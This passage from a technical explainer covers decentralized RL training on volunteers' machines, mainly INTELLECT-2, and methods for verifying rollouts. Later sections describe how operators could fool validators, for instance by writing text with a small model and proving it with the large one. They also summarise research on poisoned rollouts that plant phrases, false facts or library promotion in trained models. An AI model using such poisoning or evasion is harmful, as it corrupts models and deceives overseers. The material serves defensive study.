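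ECHO-2's runs are direct evidence that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters are practical on 32 GB cards, but its 32-billion-parameter run saved little money. Qwen3.8-27B might be a better choice near the larger size, since an FP8 copy fits on one card. Qwen reports that it solves 61.7% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6, although the two scores come from different test set-ups. Reinforcement learning with FP8 rollouts from this model on gaming cards has not yet been tested.

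Cards with 80 GB of memory can run models with up to 32 billion parameters. Li, Nie and colleagues ran models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on H800s, with maximum text lengths of 64,000, 32,000 and 16,000 tokens respectively. *RLBoost* (2025) used pairs of H100s for the same range of sizes and replayed a real record of spot machine availability. A pair leaves QwQ-32B 95 GB for its cache, enough for 11 full-length rollouts, compared with one on a single card.

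Larger models need more GPUs per copy. ECHO-2 did not test a 70-billion-parameter model, which would take 140 GB in BF16, because of a limited computing budget. A copy of Beam in FP8 would fit on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs, but volunteers would need at least 16 RTX 5090s to hold the weights alone. Every token would also incur a network delay between stages.

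## INTELLECT-2, a complete run on volunteers' machines

Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training software and rents out GPUs, released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. It had carried out several training runs over two weeks, using rollouts from volunteers' machines. The model has 32 billion parameters, close to the practical limit for rollout workers built from gaming cards.

### Who ran which part

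Prime Intellect kept control of everything except rollout generation. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a trusted training cluster, trusted validators, trusted relay servers that passed on new weights, and a central orchestrator that handed out work. No volunteer computed gradients or updated weights, although *ECHO-2* describes the training as permissionless as well as the rollout generation.

To join, a volunteer installed worker software that checked the machine's GPUs, memory, storage and connection, then registered it on a decentralized ledger, a shared record of runs and contributions. The orchestrator regularly looked for new machines and sent each one a signed invitation, so workers didn't need to know the orchestrator's address in advance and couldn't easily flood it with requests. Each machine then sent regular signals called heartbeats and received tasks in reply. The orchestrator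 dropped any machine that missed too many heartbeats, but the machine could register again later.

Anyone could therefore offer a machine, but the run still depended on Prime Intellect's servers. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that the orchestrator and the service that listed new machines were potential single points of failure, and they planned to replace both with a peer-to-peer network.

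At the launch, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to take part. The four cards have 96 GB of memory in total. The model's weights take up 65 GB, which leaves room for three rollouts of 32,768 tokens or eleven of 10,000.

The paper thanks 18 contributors, and two of the user names resemble its authors' names. It mentions full servers of H100s but doesn't state how many GPUs took part or how much of the work was done on gaming cards. The run is therefore better evidence that outsiders' machines can supply rollouts than that gaming cards can.

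### Distributing the weights

SHARDCAST, a library that works like a content delivery network, sent new weights to the workers. It splits the 62 GB weight file into shards and sends them to the relay servers. Workers can download the first shards before the relays have received the last ones.

If every worker chose the fastest relay, they would overload it. Each worker therefore requests a test file from all the relays, estimates their bandwidth b and success rate s, and picks relay j with probability

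$$P(j) = \frac{s_j\,b_j}{\sum_k s_k\,b_k}$$

Suppose one relay delivers 600 megabits per second and never fails, while another delivers 800 but fails half the time. Their expected speeds are 600 and 400, so the worker picks the reliable one 60% of the time. It keeps updating its estimates and sometimes tries a relay it has rarely used, in case conditions have improved.

Once a worker has all the shards, it compares a hash of the assembled file with the trainer's. If they differ, it discards the file and tries the next version, because a second download of the same version would probably arrive too late to be useful. The check protects honest volunteers, who could otherwise be penalized for rollouts generated from damaged weights.

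ECHO-2's workers forward weights to each other, but Jaghouar and colleagues decided against this. Forwarding would have revealed the workers' internet addresses to one another, and a malicious participant could have used those addresses to attack the rest.

### One RL step by the clock

A server tells the workers which RL step still needs rollouts. Each worker generates answers for that step, computes their rewards and uploads the results as a file. For programming tasks, it also runs the policy's code against the unit tests in an isolated environment. Validators then use a method called TOPLOC to check that the rollouts came from the right model. If they reject a file, the system penalises the machine that sent it and removes that machine from the run.

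Jaghouar and colleagues report timings for two runs. The experimental run, TARGET-SHORT, had target reasoning lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the main run, TARGET-LONG, had targets of 2,000 to 10,000. The table combines these timings into one sequence. Times are in minutes from when the trainer finishes version n of the policy, assuming that the broadcast starts immediately.

| Event | TARGET-SHORT | TARGET-LONG |
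|---|---|---|
| Broadcast of version n ends | 14 | 14 |
| Trainer finishes version n + 1 | 22 | 21 |
| First rollouts from version n arrive | about 24 | not reported |
| Full batch from version n has passed the checks | about 36 | about 43 |
| Trainer finishes version n + 2 | 44 | 42 |

Workers' connections averaged about 590 megabits per second, and those with faster connections started generating earlier. Checking usually took less than a minute, partly because the validators examined only a random sample of the submitted data.

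These times explain why the run used two-step asynchrony, in which the trainer uses rollouts that are two RL steps old. With a lag of one step, TARGET-SHORT's trainer would have needed the batch after 22 minutes and waited another 14 minutes for it. With a lag of two, it needed the batch after 44 minutes, eight minutes after the batch was ready. With the same lag, TARGET-LONG's batch arrived about a minute late.

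The workers also had to complete a batch every 21 or 22 minutes to keep up. In TARGET-LONG, a full batch took 29 minutes from the end of the broadcast, so the workers could keep pace only by generating rollouts for more than one batch during that time. This is plausible because they didn't have to stop during downloads. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect, though they don't report what share of the time the trainer was idle.

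### The training recipe

Training started from QwQ-32B and used 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python programming tasks. Each RL step used 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. The trainer divided these 4,096 answers into eight batches of 512, one for each optimizer step. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, and a rollout could be up to about 32,000 tokens long.

The trainer averaged the GRPO objective over all tokens in a batch, instead of averaging within each rollout first, so each token had the same influence whether its rollout was long or short. To avoid wasting computation on padding, the trainer packed several rollouts into one long sequence and adjusted the attention calculation to keep them separate.

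Choosing problems of the right difficulty made a large difference in preliminary tests. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public set of mathematics problems, its rewards barely improved until they kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The rewards then improved markedly. The launch post describes a looser rule for INTELLECT-2's own data, under which the developers kept problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved up to 75% of the time.

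The target lengths were also meant to help with unequal hardware. According to the launch post, slower machines would get problems with short targets and faster machines would get problems with long ones, so that they all finished at about the same time. But this works only if the policy follows the targets, and INTELLECT-2 didn't learn to do so reliably. Its length penalties fell much more slowly than in tests with smaller models, and the runs ended before the penalties levelled off.

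### Training on rollouts two steps old

Before the main runs, Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether old rollouts would harm learning. They reproduced DeepScaleR's synchronous training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and compared it with asynchronous runs at lags of up to four RL steps. Even at a lag of four steps, rewards followed the same course as the synchronous run's.

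This result supports the choice of a two-step lag, but INTELLECT-2's policy was about 20 times larger and could generate texts 16 times as long. Each RL step contained eight optimizer steps, so with a lag of two RL steps the rollouts were 16 optimizer steps old when the trainer began to use them and 23 by the last batch. ECHO-2's training diverged when the lag limit was 22 optimizer steps. INTELLECT-2's low learning rate may have helped it tolerate a similar lag.

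The trainer did not correct for this lag. It calculated each token's "old" probability with the weights it had at the start of its own update, not the weights that had generated the rollout. Clipping therefore limited how much a probability could change during one RL step, but not how much it could change in total since the rollout was generated. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.50 when the worker generated it and 0.60 when the trainer began its update. A ratio based on the worker's weights would start at 1.2, already the clipping limit. INTELLECT-2's ratio started at 1, so the trainer could raise the probability to 0.72 before reaching that limit.

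With this method, the trainer doesn't need the probabilities that volunteers report, but it also leaves any training-inference mismatch uncorrected.

### Instabilities

Training often became unstable as the models got larger. The limit of 4 on the probability ratio for wrong answers prevented the sudden spikes, but other problems developed more slowly. In tests on mathematics problems, the gradient's size, or norm, kept growing in both 32-billion-parameter models, while smaller models remained stable. The developers used gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. This delayed the instability but didn't remove its cause. Their limit for the main runs was 0.1, so the trainer would multiply a gradient with a norm of 0.5 by one fifth.

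Another warning sign was entropy, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are. The entropy term in the training objective fell, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and every preliminary run collapsed soon afterwards. A stronger KL penalty delayed the collapse but slowed learning, so Jaghouar and colleagues didn't consider it an effective remedy.

QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although both came from the same pretrained model. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning had made it more fragile. They also traced one type of collapse to torch.compile, a feature that converts the training program into faster GPU code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed with torch.compile on but remained stable for 1,200 steps without it, so they disabled it, which slightly increased memory use.

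These remedies all changed the trainer, so they don't depend on who owns the rollout workers. It is unclear how much staleness contributed to the slower instabilities, because Jaghouar and colleagues compared different lags only on the small model.

### The scores

After training, INTELLECT-2 scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on four of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Difference |
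|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

An AIME test has 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain on AIME24 is about two thirds of a problem per attempt, and the gain on AIME25 is practically zero. The paper gives no margins of error. INTELLECT-2 was also instructed to think for 10,000 tokens, while QwQ-32B received its default prompt, so some of the difference could come from the prompt. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the lower IFEval score to training only on mathematics and programming.

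Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) acknowledges that large general gains were difficult because QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Rewards on the training problems still rose significantly in both runs. The system could therefore collect rollouts from strangers' machines, check them and use them to improve a 32-billion-parameter policy on its training tasks. But the benchmark scores are weak evidence that this produced a more capable model.

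The scores also can't show whether using volunteers' machines made learning worse. Testing this would require a second 32-billion-parameter run with the same recipe and fresh rollouts from a single data centre. A weaker starting model would also have left more room for improvement.

### Prime Intellect's move to managed hardware

Prime Intellect next used volunteers' machines to produce a dataset. *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) invited anyone to join without approval or a waiting list, using their own GPUs or ones rented from the company. According to *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined within three days and the project produced four million reasoning traces. At least 736 of the GPUs were H100s or H200s in eight-GPU servers, so most were not gaming cards. The project was not a reinforcement learning run, because existing models generated all the data and it did not update a policy. The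 company announced that it would use the tasks in its next distributed reinforcement learning run.

Its next major model, INTELLECT-3, was instead trained on a single cluster. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe training the 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on up to 512 H200 GPUs with fast links between them. For reinforcement learning, they used 128 GPUs for the trainer and 352 for rollouts. Their report mentions no volunteers or validators for rollouts. The "untrusted code" in the report is code that the policy writes during its tasks.

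INTELLECT-3 kept much of the earlier design. Prime Intellect writes in its announcement of the model, *INTELLECT-3*, that its work on INTELLECT-2 had convinced it that reinforcement learning would be asynchronous. Each RL step again used 16 answers to each of 256 prompts and took about 25 minutes, although rollouts could now be twice as long. Workers switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout, and the system discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the policy. Without these switches, a step took more than twice as long.

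INTELLECT-3 changed how the trainer handled probabilities. It used those the workers had recorded, as Hou and colleagues' method does, and ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.5 or above 5. Senghaas and colleagues found this essential because training-inference mismatch could crash a run after several days. The mismatch may also have contributed to INTELLECT-2's instabilities, but that run's method couldn't detect it.

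INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME24 and 88.0% on AIME25, far above INTELLECT-2's scores. But the INTELLECT-3 run was centralized, started from a different model and included extensive training on written solutions before reinforcement learning, so its scores don't show what distributed training can achieve.

The model's size may be one reason for the move to a single cluster. In BF16, its weights are 212 GB, and broadcasting them in full at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take 48 minutes, almost as long as two RL steps. Even in FP8, the weights wouldn't fit on four RTX 3090s, which were enough for a volunteer to join INTELLECT-2.

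Prime Intellect then turned its training software into a commercial service called Lab. The company's *Introducing Lab* (2026) announced the public beta in February, and the service became generally available in May, according to Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*. Customers supply the tasks and the rules for scoring answers. According to the company's *Releasing Lab*, Prime Intellect manages the trainer, the rollout workers and the transfer of weights between them. The service trains low-rank adapters for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and users completed more than 10,000 runs during the beta. Many outsiders can train models through Lab, but they don't contribute untrusted rollout workers.

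### Later training on an open network

Grail, the platform on which Miahi and Belilovsky tested their weight patches, did continue with untrusted workers. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a division of work much like INTELLECT-2's. Participants called miners generate rollouts, validators check them, and a single trainer updates the policy. The blockchain network Bittensor provides identities and coordination, and the validators' scores determine the miners' rewards.

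The accuracy gains of about 50 percentage points in Miahi and Belilovsky's test are stronger evidence than INTELLECT-2's scores that untrusted workers can support substantial learning. But the model they trained had only 7 billion parameters and started with far more room to improve, so the result doesn't show that the same method could improve an already strong model.

According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the team behind grail cited a 14-minute weight transfer in an earlier project as the reason decentralized reinforcement learning was 10 to 20 times slower than centralized training. If they meant INTELLECT-2, its timings don't support this estimate, because the trainer kept working during the broadcast and rarely waited. For a slowdown that large, the machines would have to stop for every transfer and compute for only about a minute between transfers.

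Grail's future on Bittensor is uncertain. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, a podcast page, reports that Covenant AI, the company that ran grail, withdrew from Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over the network's governance.

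## Checking that a rollout came from the right model

INTELLECT-2 and grail both trained on rollouts from strangers' machines, so their validators had to check that each worker sampled its tokens from the required version of the policy, at the required numerical precision, in response to the assigned prompt. A dishonest operator could run a smaller model, keep using old weights to avoid a download, round the weights to four bits so that they fit on a cheaper GPU, or answer an easier problem.

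The prompt is the easiest part of a rollout to check. INTELLECT-2's workers picked their problems with a random-number generator. Jaghouar and colleagues set its seed to the worker's address multiplied by the RL step number, plus the number of submissions the worker had made for that step. A validator can repeat the draw to check that the worker answered the right problems, but it is much harder to check which model wrote the answers.

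### Why validators need a tolerance

A validator can't reliably check a rollout by running the policy again and comparing every bit, because the same input doesn't always give the same output. As with training-inference mismatch, rounding makes a GPU's sums depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order can vary with the type of GPU, the software and the number of other requests in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it took the most probable token at every position.

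Validators therefore compare results within a tolerance. Checking still takes less compute than generating, because a finished text needs only a prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decoding. At that rate, checking every rollout would take 20% to 33% of the GPU time used to generate them. Jaghouar and colleagues write that checks can be up to 100 times faster than generation. Their figure probably compares how long one response takes, including the wait while tokens are generated one at a time, rather than total GPU time.

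### TOPLOC step by step

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced INTELLECT-2's method in *TOPLOC*. At each token, the policy's last layer computes a list of numbers, called the final hidden state, that determines the next token's probabilities. In Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the worker saves the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values and their positions in the list.

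The largest numbers in a hidden state are the most reproducible, because rounding can wipe out a small number when two nearly equal values cancel. Ong and colleagues compared hidden states from 2,000 responses. When the validator recomputed them, 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers had the same exponent (the power of two that sets a number's scale), compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

The worker then compresses the 128 pairs of positions and values. It divides each position by a number m, chosen so that all the remainders differ, and finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 (remainder, value) points. The polynomial has 128 two-byte coefficients, so with m the proof takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states. A rollout of 30,000 tokens needs about 240 kilobytes of proofs, which is twice the size of its text but still quick to upload. Producing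 the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%.

The validator runs the text through prefill with the correct weights and finds the 128 largest numbers in its own hidden states. It uses the polynomial to recover the worker's values at those positions, then counts how many exponents differ. If a position wasn't among the worker's 128, the polynomial gives an essentially random value, which almost always counts as a mismatch. Where the exponents agree, the validator compares the mantissas, which give a number's exact value within its scale and have 128 possible values in BF16. It rejects the proof if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 or a median above 8.

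| Case tested | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Honest work also stayed within the other two limits, with a highest mean of 6.3 and a highest median of 4. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no missed cheating. But they chose the limits after analysing these same errors, so the result doesn't show how the method performs on new data. In their GPU comparisons, three models each generated 512-token responses to 400 prompts. INTELLECT-2's rollouts could be 60 times as long. Even with no mistakes in 1,200 responses, the true rate of mistakes could be as high as 0.25% (at 95% confidence).

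TOPLOC is less reliable when the change to the model is small. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between FP8 and BF16, and expect to distinguish them reliably only if the worker and validator have the same hardware set-up and attention software. Jaghouar and colleagues state that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it does not with its fixed limits. The fixed limits seem to be the problem, because a classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained on TOPLOC's measurements detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly. If the organisers themselves allow FP8 rollouts, the validator needs an FP8 copy of the model to compare them with.

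Ong and colleagues also say that slight gradient updates are hard to detect. Successive versions of a policy differ only by updates like these, so a validator may not be able to tell whether a worker used the newest weights or the previous version. This does little harm if the run already tolerates rollouts from weights that are several steps old.

### When a small model writes and the large one reads

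TOPLOC has a more serious gap. A valid proof shows that someone ran the right model on a text, but another model could have written the text. An operator can generate the rollout with a small model, run the large policy over it in one prefill pass, and submit valid proofs.

An operator could save GPU time by generating a rollout with a small model, then running the large model's prefill on it to produce the proofs. If prefill takes a quarter of the GPU time of decoding with the large model, and the small model takes a twentieth, the operator saves 70%. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing because producing the proofs requires running the full model anyway, but their own estimate of prefill speed weakens that argument. The operator still needs enough memory for the large model, so the trick doesn't help someone whose GPU has too little.

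To detect rollouts from a smaller model, INTELLECT-2's validators checked the probability that the large policy gave to each submitted token, which was available from the same prefill pass. When a model samples from its own probabilities, most of the chosen tokens have a probability near 1, and lower values become steadily rarer. Text from a smaller model contains many more tokens that the large policy would almost never choose, which adds a second peak near 0 to the distribution.

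An operator can also save work by ending a rollout early. The validators therefore required each rollout either to reach the maximum length or to finish with an end-of-text token that the policy gave a probability above 0.1. This rule also rejects some honest work. If the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.05 at some position, an honest worker will stop there one time in twenty and fail the check.

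Operators who know about these tests can try to evade them. For example, an operator could use the large policy to replace only the small model's least probable tokens, which would remove the peak near 0. Karvonen and colleagues tried a related trick on a Llama model with 4-bit weights. They adjusted the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, until the average log-probability matched the original model's. A detector based on this average then did little better than chance.

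Probability checks can also help against deliberately poisoned text. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) found them suitable mainly when all the machines have the same model. These checks cannot identify a rollout that the right model generated without tampering but that still harms training.

### Checking the random choices

These evasions are possible because sampling is random, so a worker could plausibly return many different texts. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, removes nearly all of this freedom by giving the worker and the validator the same seed. The inference program vLLM picks a token by adding random noise to every token's logit (the score that determines its probability) and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so only one token is correct at each position, apart from rounding errors.

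The validator computes the logits ℓ through prefill, adds the same noise g multiplied by the temperature T, and finds the token t̂ with the highest total. If the worker submitted token t*, its score is

$$\delta = \big(\ell[\hat t] + T g[\hat t]\big) - \big(\ell[t^*] + T g[t^*]\big)$$

Suppose T is 1 and two tokens, A and B, have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and noise values of 0.3 and 1.0. Their totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so B is correct and scores 0, while A scores 0.2. Rounding can change which token has the highest total only if the top totals are almost equal. In tests, more than 98% of honestly generated tokens matched exactly. The validator averages the scores over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the result with scores from trusted machines.

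Karvonen and colleagues tested models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting an FP8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a single long rollout could often be enough. The worker doesn't have to send any extra data. But the organisers have to assign the seeds, because an operator who chose them could try many and submit whichever text was most convenient.

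Mixed hardware makes the test less sensitive. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on both A100s and H200s, Token-DiFR's standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it could when the validator's hardware and software matched the worker's. Even when running the correct model, Hugging Face's software gave results that differed from vLLM's by about as much as those from an FP8 cache did. A project with volunteers would therefore probably have to prescribe the inference software. Speculative decoding would need its own version of the test, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't evaluated one.

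They also developed Activation-DiFR, which compresses hidden states with a random projection instead of picking the largest numbers. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model wrote the text, so they recommend combining it with Token-DiFR where confidence matters most.

### Other ways to verify the calculation

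The proof used on grail also uses hidden states. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, for each token it takes the 32 largest dimensions of the hidden state, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and reduces them to a four-byte sketch. Its tolerances adapt to differences between GPUs. The sketches take up half as much space per token as TOPLOC's proofs, even though they cover every token.

Miahi and Belilovsky put the security of these sketches at about 148 bits, which would make it practically impossible to guess valid ones. This figure does not cover an operator who generates text with a smaller model and then runs the correct model on it. They also write that the proof prevents workers from using outdated weights. To do that, it would have to detect the very small changes in weights between versions.

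**Repeating the work.** *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the company Gensyn in which at least two workers run the same program. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results to find the first operation on which they disagree, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one worker is honest. If all the workers are dishonest, it can accept a false result, and if they all submit the same false result, no dispute arises.

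Verde requires honest workers to produce bit-for-bit identical results, so Gensyn's RepOps software makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. This made inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98% longer on an 80 GB A100. Using two workers brings the total to about four times the normal computation. RepOps also supported only FP32 and one GPU per worker. INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model needs about 130 GB in FP32, so this version couldn't have checked its rollouts. *TAO* (2025) also commits to a model's individual operations but tolerates small floating-point differences.

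Repeating all the work also uses up machines. *SENTINEL* (2026), which presents a way to check decentralized training, gives an example in which 160 of 320 workers would only repeat the others' work. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the network's own machines do the checking. A publicly verifiable random draw assigns each machine to generate or check, and the machine can't tell during prefill which role it has.

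**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program ran correctly without anyone rerunning it or trusting the worker. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM, an earlier system, would take about 23 days to prepare the proofs for a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming separate work for every token. Proving one prefill pass over the finished text could take much less computation, but to show that the model wrote the text, the proof would also have to cover the seeded choice of each token.

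Newer results are faster but still far from practical for rollouts. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) tested proofs for eight successive blocks of a trained transformer. In its benchmark, producing a proof took 41 seconds on average, whereas an ordinary GPU runs a transformer block in well under a second. Checking a proof took 0.18 seconds, and each block's proof was about 19 kilobytes. The proof also didn't tie the result to a particular request, which a rollout system would need to stop operators from resubmitting old proofs.

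**Trusted hardware.** Some chips can measure the software they load and sign a report with a key from the manufacturer. A validator can check the signature instead of the calculation, and the worker runs at nearly full speed. But the validator has to trust the manufacturer, and an operator who extracts the key can sign false reports. This risk is greater when the operator has physical access to the machine. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU with this feature, so the older RTX 3090s that could join INTELLECT-2 don't have it.

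| Method | Extra computing | What it depends on | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC with token checks | About 1% for the worker and a prefill pass for the validator | An honest validator and suitable limits | That the policy chose the tokens, if the operator evades the probability test |
| Token-DiFR | A prefill pass for the validator | An honest validator, assigned seeds and known sampling software | Small deviations on mixed hardware |
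| grail's hidden-state proof | Sketches for the worker and a prefill pass for the validator | An honest validator and suitable limits | That the policy chose the tokens |
| Verde | At least double; about four times for an 8-billion-parameter model | One honest worker and identical arithmetic | The result, if all the workers collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | At least 10,000 times for the worker | Sound cryptography | Any step outside the proof, such as sampling |
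| Trusted hardware | Little | The manufacturer and the chip's physical security | The calculation itself, if someone has extracted the key |

Token-DiFR looks the most promising for rollouts on mixed consumer hardware, because it checks both the model and the sampling using a prefill pass. TOPLOC has the stronger record in practice, since INTELLECT-2 used it in a complete run.

### When random audits deter cheating

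INTELLECT-2's validators checked only a random sample of the submitted data, so they depended partly on deterrence. Whether it works depends on what a dishonest operator can gain and lose. Suppose an operator receives a payment R for each file, and generating the file honestly costs C. Cheating reduces the cost by s. The validator audits a file with probability q and always detects cheating when it does. A caught operator loses the payment and a deposit S, known as a stake. The expected profits are

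$$\text{honest: } R - C \qquad\qquad \text{cheating: } (1-q)R - (C-s) - qS$$

Honest work is more profitable if

$$q\,(S+R) > s$$

To deter cheating, the audit probability multiplied by the sum of the stake and the lost payment must exceed what a worker saves by cheating. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) bases its verification protocol on the related idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing strategy alone.

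At ECHO-2's price for an RTX 5090, a file that takes an hour to generate costs $0.35. If a small model writes the text and the policy only reads it, the operator might save 70%, or about $0.25. With a payment of $0.50 and no stake, the validator would have to audit about half of all files to make this unprofitable. A stake of $10 lowers the required audit rate to 2.3%. The operator must also submit the file before learning whether the validator will audit it.

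Audits can miss cheating and can also reject honest work. If an audit catches a cheater with probability d and wrongly rejects an honest file with probability f, the condition becomes

$$q\,(d-f)(S+R) > s$$

A test that catches only half the cheating therefore requires at least twice as many audits. False alarms cost honest operators qf(S + R) per file on average. With 5% audits and a 1% false-alarm rate, this is half a cent for the $10 stake, but $0.15, the operator's entire profit, for a $300 stake. A validator can avoid this by auditing less often when the stake is larger, but each false alarm still costs an honest volunteer more.

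Expelling workers after one failure makes false alarms more damaging. Under the same 5% audits and 1% false-alarm rate, an honest worker has a 39% chance of expulsion within 1,000 files. *SENTINEL* counts violations and lets the count recover, so one odd result doesn't lead to a ban. If false alarms are independent, an honest worker has an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20 audits but only a 0.1% chance of failing at least three. But unusual hardware or software can make the same worker fail repeatedly, in which case allowing more violations only delays its expulsion.

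Expulsion is also a weak penalty if the operator can return under a new name. Someone who expects $30 in future profit has a reason to protect a good record, but not if a new identity is free. Then only the risk of losing the payment and the stake deters cheating, and without a stake the validator must again audit half the files. Organisers can create a stake by delaying payment for the first 20 files, so that a new worker soon has $10 to lose. Until then, they can audit its files more often.

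Grail's miners earned tokens issued through Bittensor. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) explains that each project on the network can have up to 256 participants, and that 41% of its newly issued tokens go to miners. The cap on participants may make new identities harder to obtain. But the deterrent depends on the token's price. If the price halves while the saving in GPU rent from cheating stays the same, validators have to audit twice as often, assuming the stake is also in tokens.

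The condition applies only to operators who cheat to save money. An operator who wants to damage the model may accept the loss. If validators audit 5% of files, that operator can submit an average of 19 files before the first audit, and all of them reach the trainer.

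## Malicious rollouts, false rewards and selective submission

An operator with valid TOPLOC proofs can still write text that teaches the policy an unwanted behaviour, report a false score, or generate honest rollouts and submit only some of them.

The last two change the advantages directly. The table uses the group from the first section, in which two of eight rollouts were correct.

| What the trainer receives | Apparent success rate | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
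|---|---|---|---|
| All eight rollouts with true scores | 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong rollout scored as correct | 37.5% | +1.29 | +1.29 for that rollout, −0.77 for the others |
| Every score reversed | 75% | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Four failures withheld | 50% | +1 | −1 |
| Both correct rollouts withheld | 0% | None submitted | 0 |

### Text that plants a behaviour

Someone who plants text in rollouts wants to influence the finished model, for example to make it recommend a piece of software or cost more to run. GRPO is vulnerable because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the right answer and also contains an unrelated phrase, the update makes both more probable. Rollouts from honest workers almost never contain the phrase, so they can't cancel this effect.

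Blagoev and colleagues tested such attacks on participants who each trained their own model and exchanged rollouts as text. Every participant recomputed the scores of the rollouts it received, so reporting false scores would have had no effect. In the "vertical" setting, each participant picked its own prompts and generated whole groups. In the "horizontal" setting, all participants answered the same prompts and each contributed part of every group.

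The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, so a quarter of the rollouts were poisoned. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and solved school mathematics problems, some by writing code. Each iteration used 12 rollouts for each of 32 prompts, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives results averaged over five runs of 100 iterations, and the effect of two defences.

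| Planted behaviour | Setting | Result in the honest models | Check of token probabilities | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Almost 100% success in as few as 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false arithmetic fact | Vertical | About 90% success | Failed | Models unlearned it after iteration 50 |
| Use of an outsider's code library | Horizontal | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
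| Needlessly long answers | Vertical | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The false arithmetic also made the honest models much less accurate on new questions that needed that calculation. With 3-billion-parameter models, most attacks took longer to succeed, but the attack on answer length became stronger.

How much influence a malicious participant has depends on its share of each group. Suppose a fraction f of the rollouts are poisoned and correct, while all the honest ones are wrong. The poisoned rollouts' advantage multiplied by their share is then

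$$f\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

This is 0.4 when f is one fifth, which is 80% of its maximum. The influence shrinks as the honest models improve. In a group of eight, a poisoned rollout with a correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven fail, but only +0.77 if four of them succeed.

When Blagoev and colleagues reduced the malicious share of participants, the horizontal phrase attack eventually failed. The vertical arithmetic attack stayed nearly as effective, because the attacker still controlled every rollout in its own groups. Organisers can therefore limit an attacker's influence by splitting each group among several workers, but the group must then wait for the slowest one. INTELLECT-2's workers reported advantages as well as rewards, which suggests that each worker generated whole groups.

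### How well the defences worked

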